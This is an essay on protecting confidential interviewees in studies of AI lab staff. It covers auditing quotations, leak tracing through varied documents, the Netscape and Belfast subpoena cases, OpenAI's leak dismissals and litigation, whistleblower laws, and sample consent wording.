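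Jerolmack concedes that masking is often the ethical choice, and asks only that researchers stop treating it as the default. For a lab study, this means deciding separately whether to hide the participant, the team, the lab and the event, and giving a reason for each. Hiding the participant will nearly always be justified, but hiding the lab often won't be, because staff will recognise it anyway. It is justified if the lab made it a condition of access or participants say it would make them safer.

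### *On the Run*

The sociologist Alice Goffman's *On the Run* (2014) describes young Black men in Philadelphia who lived as fugitives because of heavy policing. *What a highly controversial ethnography says about tensions* (2020) places the book in the context of the wars on crime and drugs that began in the 1980s. Goffman changed the names of the people and the neighbourhood. She also destroyed her field notes so that nobody could use them against the men, which left her with no notes to show critics who questioned the book.

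One dispute concerned a night when Goffman drove some of the men around in search of a rival gang member who had killed their friend. *Beholden to the Field or the Ivory Tower* (Diamond, 2025) recounts that critics called this a violation of her role as a researcher and a conspiracy to commit murder. Goffman described the drive as a shared expression of grief and anger, which showed the neighbourhood that the victim's friends "were doing something". The critics relied on her own account of the drive, so the two sides disagreed about what the people in the car intended. An auditor with her notes could have compared the published scene with what she wrote at the time. Reporters could have questioned the men if she had named them, but an honest answer might have sent the men to prison, and a denial would have proved little.

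Another dispute was easier to investigate because nobody needed a participant's name to look into it. The law professor Steven Lubet, one of Goffman's most persistent critics, doubted her report that Philadelphia police routinely checked the names of hospital visitors for arrest warrants. Nurses, defence lawyers, police officers and other visitors would know whether this happened, and critics knew which city to ask in because Goffman had named it. A similar compromise would suit a lab study, which could name the institution and hide the individuals.

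Lubet went on to argue that ethnographers should name sources and check facts much as journalists or lawyers do. The dispute over *On the Run* is a poor basis for such a general rule, because one case cannot show how often masked studies contain mistakes. A social scientist writing for New Legal Realism similarly argues that the study of ethnographers' ethics should begin with their standard practices, not with an unusual case that attracted the media. *On the Run* does show that the right check depends on the claim. Anyone who can find other staff or records can check a study's claim that a named lab regularly shortens tests before launches. Checking a claim about what one participant saw on one afternoon requires the transcript. There may be no document that can settle why a manager shortened a test.

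### A colleague who knows the names

The easiest safeguard to borrow from newsrooms is to have a second person know who the sources are. A colleague who did not conduct the interviews could confirm that each participant exists and works where the study says, and compare the quotations with the recordings. This would catch an interviewer who invented a participant, as well as many honest mistakes.

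In 2010 Corbett was making occasional spot checks to see whether editors at the Times knew the names of unnamed sources, as the rule required. Some sections also attached a note to each story identifying the editor who knew. A research team could keep a similar record of which colleague checked each interview, leaving out the participant's name. Readers would still have to trust that the colleague would report a problem even if it embarrassed a friend.

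### An auditor from outside

An auditor with no stake in the study can offer readers stronger assurance. The auditor would visit the researcher's office, read transcripts on an offline computer, take no copies and publish a short statement of what they had checked. They don't need to see names if a separate person has already confirmed the interviewees' employment, but they must have no ties to any lab.

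Suppose a study prints 60 quotations and the auditor picks 15 at random. If the researcher has distorted six of the 60, the auditor has an 84% chance of finding at least one. If the researcher has invented a single quotation, the chance of finding it is 25%. A random sample is therefore likely to reveal general carelessness but will probably miss a single fabrication. The auditor should also check every quotation that supports a main conclusion, and read enough of the surrounding conversation to see whether the researcher has left out a qualification.

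If a team deletes its recordings within 48 hours, as Field and colleagues promised to do, an auditor who comes later can check only the transcripts the team made. An auditor could listen to a few recordings within those two days, before anyone knows which passages will matter. Otherwise the researcher has to keep the recordings longer, and participants must agree to this before they speak. Even with the recordings, an audit can confirm only that a participant said managers had halved the time for a test, not that the managers had done so.

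### Restricted archives

An archive that admits only approved researchers would let others reanalyse the interviews years later, with questions the original team did not think of. It would also have answered some of the doubts about *On the Run*. For lab staff it is the riskiest of these options, because the full transcripts remain while the tools for identifying speakers improve, and a court may order the archive to hand them over.

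A researcher could deposit only a table of the events that participants described, with the type of event, the year and the number of first-hand accounts. Others could then check the study's counts and compare labs, but they could not check whether the researcher had understood an account correctly. Participants who want their full interviews preserved can each choose this and set a date before which nobody may open them.

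### Several accounts of one event

The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source for anonymous material and advises that the sources be independent. Three lab employees who learned of a shortened test from the same angry message count as one source. Researchers should ask each participant how they know about an event, and count only those who were present or who learned of it by separate routes.

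Corroboration makes a finding more convincing but can make participants easier to identify. Suppose six people attended the meeting at which a manager halved the time for testing. If the study reports one attendee's account, an attendee who was not interviewed has five colleagues to suspect, each with a 20% chance of being the participant. If the study reports three attendees' accounts, each colleague's chance of being a participant rises to 60%, which a manager might be willing to act on.

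Researchers can reduce this risk by writing "more than one person" instead of "three of the six people present", or by combining several events. "Eight participants described five occasions on which managers shortened a test, and at least two people witnessed each" is good evidence of a pattern and doesn't reveal who attended which meeting. Documents can also support an account, but a participant who opens an internal file to confirm a memory may leave a record that an investigator can find. Researchers should therefore look for published documents first and should not ask anyone to fetch private ones.

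### Naming the participants who want it

Some participants would rather speak on the record, and readers can then check what they say against their other public statements. Hao's book names Mophat Okinyi, who reviewed disturbing text for an OpenAI contractor in Kenya, and his account of what the work did to his family would carry less weight if it were attributed to "a former contractor". The Associated Press tells reporters to try again at the end of an interview to get material on the record. Researchers can also raise the choice at the end, when participants know what they have said. They should offer it only once and accept the first answer, so that nobody feels researchers will take them less seriously if they stay anonymous.

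Named participants can make the others easier to find. If four members of a team of seven appear by name and the study also quotes an unnamed member, readers will suspect the remaining three. The researcher can keep all seven as possible sources by letting named participants give some passages anonymously and saying so in the methods section. Reuters sensibly limits such arrangements by barring its journalists from quoting a source as saying one thing on the record and the opposite on background. If an employee praises the lab's leaders on the record and attacks them anonymously, quoting both statements would mislead readers, so the researcher should ask the employee to withdraw one.

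## Leak investigations, subpoenas and legal protection

Even if a study's text contains no identifying details, related records can expose a participant. An investigator can identify the participant from an interview entry in a work calendar without comparing writing styles, and a court can order the researcher to hand over a recording.

### What each record reveals

The researcher can choose not to make some of these records, but the lab's systems make others automatically, and neither the researcher nor the participant can reliably delete those.

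| Record | What it reveals | How to avoid it | If it already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries and emails | That the two were in contact, and when | Use personal accounts from the first message | The lab may keep copies of anything the participant deletes |
| Work devices and office networks | Calls, visits to the study's website, typed text | Use a personal device away from the office | Only the lab can delete its logs |
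| Access logs for internal files | Who opened a file, and when | Ask participants to look nothing up | Only the lab can delete them |
| Recordings | The participant's voice and every word | Take notes instead | Delete them after checking the transcript |
| Cloud transcription | The same, on another company's servers | Transcribe on an offline computer | The provider may keep backups |
| Signed consent forms | A name tied to the study | Ask the ethics board to waive the signature | Store them apart from transcripts until the retention period ends |
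| Payment records | A name and often a bank account | Pay nothing, or give to a charity | The finance office usually has to keep them for years |
| Company documents | Possibly which employee received that copy | Refuse them | Deleting the researcher's copy leaves the lab's logs intact |

Access logs can expose a participant who opens an old incident report the evening before the interview to check dates, even if nobody has asked them for documents. Relying on memory avoids this risk but leaves some errors in the account.

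Researchers can often do without a signed consent form. US rules for federally funded research allow an ethics board to waive the signature if the form would be the only record linking a participant to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. The researcher then reads the consent text aloud and notes that the participant agreed. Field and colleagues instead recorded participants saying "I confirm". A voice can also identify a participant, so this method protects them only once the researcher deletes the recording.

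Payment is even easier to avoid, since a $50 voucher means little to most lab employees. To issue one, a university's finance office may need the participant's name and address.

When researchers have to keep a record of who took part, they can store it separately from the answers, for example by giving a colleague the list that links participant numbers to names. This limits the damage if someone steals one of the files, but it offers little protection against a court, which can order both people to produce what they hold.

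### When deletion is no longer lawful

Researchers may generally delete records on a schedule they set in advance, unless a law, a funder or their university requires them to keep the records longer. US rules for federally funded research, for instance, require institutions to keep signed consent forms for at least three years after a study ends.

In the United States, someone who receives a subpoena, an order to testify or produce evidence, must keep whatever it covers. Someone who can reasonably foresee becoming a party to a lawsuit must preserve relevant records even before it begins. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and can be one even before the investigation starts. A researcher who hears that a lab is looking for a leaker and immediately deletes recordings due for deletion next month could be in serious trouble. They should stop all deletion, including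 automatic deletion, and call a lawyer.

The deletion schedule determines how much material a researcher holds when a demand arrives. A researcher who conducts two interviews a week and deletes each recording after two weeks holds about four recordings at any time, while one who keeps everything until publication may hold 40. But the shorter schedule leaves an outside auditor less to check, and it doesn't erase what the researcher remembers.

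### Documents worded differently for each recipient

A company can also trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a document. If the text has two possible wordings in each of *k* places, the company can make 2^*k* versions. The example lab could give each of its 40 safety staff a unique copy by varying six places, since 2⁶ is 64. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once found a leaker by varying whether one or two spaces followed each sentence in an email.

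Even a short quotation can narrow the list of possible sources. If a study prints a sentence that contains two of the six variations, only about 10 of the 40 people will have received that wording. Paraphrasing removes differences in spacing and word choice, but not differences in fact. One copy might give the length of a test as 46 hours and another as 48. A researcher who repeats either figure also repeats the marker, so it would be safer to write "about two days".

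The best protection is to refuse internal documents and to say so in the invitation, because a researcher who has seen only one copy cannot know which details were varied to identify its recipient. The study then loses its strongest evidence, since a written order to shorten a test is much harder to dispute than somebody's memory of it.

### Leak investigations at OpenAI

The best-documented investigations took place at OpenAI. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reports that the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. At the time, outsiders did not know what the two had allegedly leaked.

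NDTV reported that Aschenbrenner later described the "leak" as a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denied. He also said he had received a formal warning after raising security concerns with the board, and that OpenAI told him this was a reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

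On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three more researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken its rules for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Straits Times reported that the case involved work with an external organisation that evaluates AI, and that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). These reports do not show that the public posts contributed to the dismissals.

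By these accounts, the information in both cases went to outside researchers or evaluators, not to the press. The company may therefore be no more lenient with a participant who sends a draft memo to an academic than with one who leaks it to a newspaper. Neither case shows how OpenAI would respond to an employee who described the workplace in an interview but shared no documents.

OpenAI has also reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT to search for leakers. The tool lists who had access to leaked information. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to a report by The Information that relied on one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

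A lab could run the same search on a published study. Suppose the study mentions one fact from a memo that 25 of the 40 safety staff opened and another from a message channel that nine of them could read. If only five people had access to both, the tool would list those five. But an access log shows who had access to information, not who talked about it. The participant may have heard both facts from colleagues, in which case all five suspects would be innocent.

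### The Netscape interviews

An outsider who wants a researcher's records has to go to court. Microsoft did so in 1998, while defending itself against a US government antitrust case. Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of its rival Netscape for a book. Microsoft subpoenaed the professors' notes, recordings, transcripts and correspondence, hoping to show that Netscape had lost its market through its own mistakes. Cusumano and Yoffie produced some correspondence and withheld the rest.

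The federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, ruled for the professors in *Cusumano v. Microsoft*. Judge Selya wrote in the court's opinion, *In Re* (1998), that academics who gather material for publication deserve as much protection as journalists, because people would stop confiding in them if courts freely ordered disclosure. A court therefore has to weigh the need for the material against the harm to confidentiality and to the flow of information.

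Microsoft had a real need, but the book named the people it quoted, so Microsoft could have questioned them directly. The professors had no part in the antitrust case. They had made interviewees a modest promise that each could see their quotations before publication and correct or object to them, and a Netscape official had sat in on the interviews. The court still found the material confidential enough to protect. The trial judge kept the power to review particular recordings in private if a quotation conflicted with other evidence.

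Part of this reasoning could work against a study with anonymous participants. Microsoft could get the information another way because the speakers' names were in the book. A lab could argue that it has no other way to get the information when a study conceals participants' names. The researcher might reply that the lab employs most of the people concerned and can question them without a court's help.

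### The Boston College interviews

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from the conflict in Northern Ireland. Interviewees signed agreements that restricted access to the recordings until their deaths unless they consented earlier. The project used codes instead of names, and only its director and a librarian were to have the key.

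In 2011 the US government subpoenaed interviews from Boston College's Belfast Project on behalf of UK authorities investigating the 1972 abduction and killing of Jean McConville. The college handed over its interviews with Brendan Hughes, a former IRA member who had died, and contested the other demands. The project's director, Ed Moloney, and an interviewer, Anthony McIntyre, brought their own legal challenge.

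*In Re* (Lynch, 2012), the First Circuit's opinion on that challenge, followed *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision that a promise of confidentiality did not entitle reporters to refuse to testify before a grand jury. The public interest in investigating crime outweighed the promise, and a treaty obligation to help a foreign investigation arguably made that interest even stronger. Fear of losing a job or of physical harm did not change the result in *Branzburg*, and Chief Judge Lynch held that academics could not have a stronger claim than reporters. Another judge, Torruella, agreed with the outcome only reluctantly and insisted that the First Amendment gives researchers some protection.

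Before the project began, the college's librarian told Moloney that he could not guarantee the college could refuse a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required agreements that protected interviewees only "to the extent American law allows", but the agreements they signed left those words out. Lynch called the situation "clearly avoidable". A proper warning would have let interviewees decide whether to talk at all, although Lynch added that it would not have given the researchers a constitutional defence.

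The coding system did not help either, because one set of subpoenas covered every interview that mentioned McConville's death, regardless of who gave it. The trial judge ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews. On the college's own appeal, the First Circuit excluded those with no relevant information (*United States v. Trs. of Boston College*, 2013). That left 11, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes.

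### Why the outcomes differed

| | Netscape | Belfast |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the interviews | A company defending a civil case | UK authorities, through the US government |
| Purpose | To support a business defence | To investigate a killing |
| Other ways to get the information | Question the people named in the book | The court did not require any |
| What the researchers had promised | A chance to challenge quotations | No release during the interviewee's lifetime without consent |
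| Outcome | The professors kept their recordings | The college had to hand over relevant interviews |

The researchers who had made the stronger promise of confidentiality lost, mainly because their case involved a criminal investigation rather than a private dispute. Lynch also wrote that the court would have reached the same result under the balancing test from the Netscape case.

A lab that sues a former employee over confidential information is in roughly the same position as Microsoft, and a researcher could ask a court to weigh the competing interests. If prosecutors are investigating the theft of a lab's trade secrets, the situation looks more like the Belfast case. Even in a civil case, the outcome is hard to predict because the First Circuit never listed the factors that courts should weigh. *Who's Quashing Who?* (2014), an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, criticizes this omission.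 The First Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in California, where several labs have their headquarters.

A researcher who has no records can still be ordered to testify. In 1993 a federal judge in Washington State jailed Rik Scarce, a doctoral candidate, for five months. Scarce had refused to tell a grand jury about interviews with an animal rights activist suspected of a raid on a university laboratory, according to AJR's *The Press & the Law*. Washington is in the same federal circuit as California. A survey researcher can avoid this risk by never learning who answered. An interviewer can only limit what they learn, for instance by asking participants not to describe crimes or trade secrets.

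The researcher's institution may also stop fighting a subpoena before the researcher does. Boston College did not appeal the order to release its interviews with Dolours Price, another former IRA member. Moloney and McIntyre tried to continue the fight without the college and failed. The interviewees had transferred ownership of their recordings to the college. Before interviewing anyone, a researcher should ask the university in writing who would own the recordings, and whether it would contest a subpoena and pay for an appeal.

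### What Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed

Civil lawsuits can also reveal who supplied information inside a lab. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman, and his lawyers used discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence, to ask who had complained to the board.

In October 2025, Musk's lawyer questioned OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo he had sent to the company's independent directors. The memo accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who publicly supported Altman's return. Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, but Musk's lawyer had a copy.

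At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. According to Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former director, testified that his approach to her had been a starting point for the board's decision. A researcher's notes could expose people in the same way, although these were executives briefing directors rather than participants in a study. If P4 says that a named colleague showed them some messages, the interview transcript identifies someone who may never have agreed to speak to the researcher. The researcher should leave such names out of their notes and transcripts from the start.

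In 2025 OpenAI also used the case to subpoena non-profits that had criticised it or supported AI regulation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI asked one of them, The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, for all its communications with former OpenAI employees, journalists, lawmakers and other advocacy groups. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to", as Landymore reported for Futurism.

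In its subpoena to Encode, which had worked on California's AI safety law, OpenAI asked about any links with Musk and Meta's chief executive, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also asked for his private messages with former employees. None of these descriptions mentions current staff, but a demand for all communications with journalists or other groups could still have revealed their names.

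OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed publicly. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune (2025).

A judge later reconsidered how much evidence OpenAI could demand, and for the time being Johnston avoided handing over everything it had requested. But *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project's legal costs, at least one of them because of the dispute. MIT and Harvard had lawyers to defend Cusumano and Yoffie, but an independent researcher might have to choose between handing over interviews and going into debt.

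### What the law protects

Most of the new AI whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger to an authority. An interview with an academic usually doesn't count as such a report, even if the participant describes the same danger.

| Protection | Who can rely on it | Does it cover talking to a researcher? | Effect on confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Certificate of Confidentiality | Participants in qualifying research | Yes, against disclosure by the researcher | None |
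| Reporters' privilege | Journalists and, in some courts, academics | Sometimes, after a court weighs the interests | None |
| California's SB 53 | Lab staff who deal with serious safety risks | No, only reports to authorities or within the company | Bars agreements that prevent protected reports |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of breaches through their work | Not normally | Agreements cannot remove the protection |
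| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Staff who warn of AI dangers or violations | No | None until it becomes law |

**Certificates of Confidentiality** come closest to what a researcher needs. They forbid the researcher to disclose identifying information in federal, state or local legal proceedings unless the participant consents. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health that collects sensitive, identifiable information receives one automatically, and other researchers can apply if their subject is related to health. A study of stress among safety staff might qualify, but one about shortened tests probably would not. The researcher must still make disclosures required by other laws, such as reports of child abuse. Few courts have tested these certificates. A certificate also does not stop a lab from searching its own calendars.

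**Reporters' privilege** is a weaker protection. According to a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the privilege is always qualified within the First Circuit, meaning that a strong enough need can override it. Most US states also have shield laws for journalists, but these generally leave out academics and do not apply in federal court. This kind of privilege lets the researcher resist an order, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing a participant it has identified by other means.

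California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reports of danger are protected only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this threshold as too high. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated the law's transparency rules, but it doesn't cover a conversation about how managers react to bad news.

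**EU law** goes further, because since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report a breach within the company or to authorities, and in some cases those who disclose it publicly, for example when earlier reports led to no action or the danger is imminent. Someone who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. But a confidential interview may not count as public disclosure, and complaints about a lab's culture may not concern a breach.

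The **US federal bill**, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), went to committee on 15 May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It would protect staff who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and entitle those who suffer retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. Unlike SB 53, it would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. AIWI wants Congress to add protection for public disclosure and a ban on using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports.

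Two senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of reaching a vote. Anyone relying on these protections would need to check whether the final act includes them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three broader bills on frontier AI were also still proposals on 4 December 2026.

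An older California law may be more useful to interviewees than any of these. It forbids employers from punishing staff for disclosing information about their working conditions, and does not limit whom they may tell. It does not cover trade secrets or other proprietary information. A court would have to decide whether pressure to stay quiet about a test counts as a working condition.

### Confidentiality agreements

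A participant's confidentiality agreement with the lab still applies during an interview, whatever the researcher promises. Some agreements cover almost everything an employee learns at work, so even a harmless account of a meeting might breach one. Researchers have usually not signed such an agreement, but a lab could still sue a researcher who urged staff to break theirs or knowingly accepted trade secrets.

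US law gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover telling an academic researcher. A participant who wants to report a danger should see a lawyer before the interview, because talking to the researcher first could complicate a protected report.

Researchers who need a lab's permission may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Cusumano and Yoffie promised not to disclose Netscape's proprietary information except under a court order, and to give Netscape notice so that it could object. A similar clause could help at an AI lab if it covers only technical secrets. Researchers should refuse any clause that gives the lab access to transcripts or participants' names.

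### Consent wording

A consent form should distinguish what the researcher controls from what a court, an employer or a colleague might do. It should not say "your answers are completely anonymous", which is false for any interview, or "we will never reveal your identity", because a judge could order the researcher to do so. Unless someone has agreed to pay the legal costs, the form should not promise that the researcher will oppose a subpoena.

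Researchers who have deleted participants' contact details cannot warn them individually about a legal demand. They can instead post a notice on the study's website, which participants can check without contacting anyone.

The wording below suits an interview study that doesn't name the lab. The researcher should change any sentence that isn't true of their study, and have a lawyer and the ethics board check the result.

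> I will know who you are, and so will one colleague, who checks that each interview took place. We will not tell your employer or anyone else that you took part, unless the law requires us to. We will not publish your name, your team or your lab, but people who work with you may still recognise something you say. You can see every quotation we want to use, with the words around it, and remove any of them until [date]. We plan to delete the recording by [date] and the list of names by [date]. If we receive or have reason to expect a legal demand before then, we may have to keep them. The university has agreed to oppose demands that it has good grounds to resist, but it may lose. If the law allows, we will post a notice at [address]. A court could also order us to say what we remember. Your employer may be able to see what you do on its devices, accounts and networks, so we ask you not to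 use them to contact us. We also ask you not to look up files for this interview, send us documents or tell us technical secrets. Your employment contract may restrict what you can tell us, and laws that protect people who report dangers to the authorities may not protect you for talking to us. We cannot give you legal advice, but you can speak to [independent lawyer] before you decide, and you do not have to tell us that you did.
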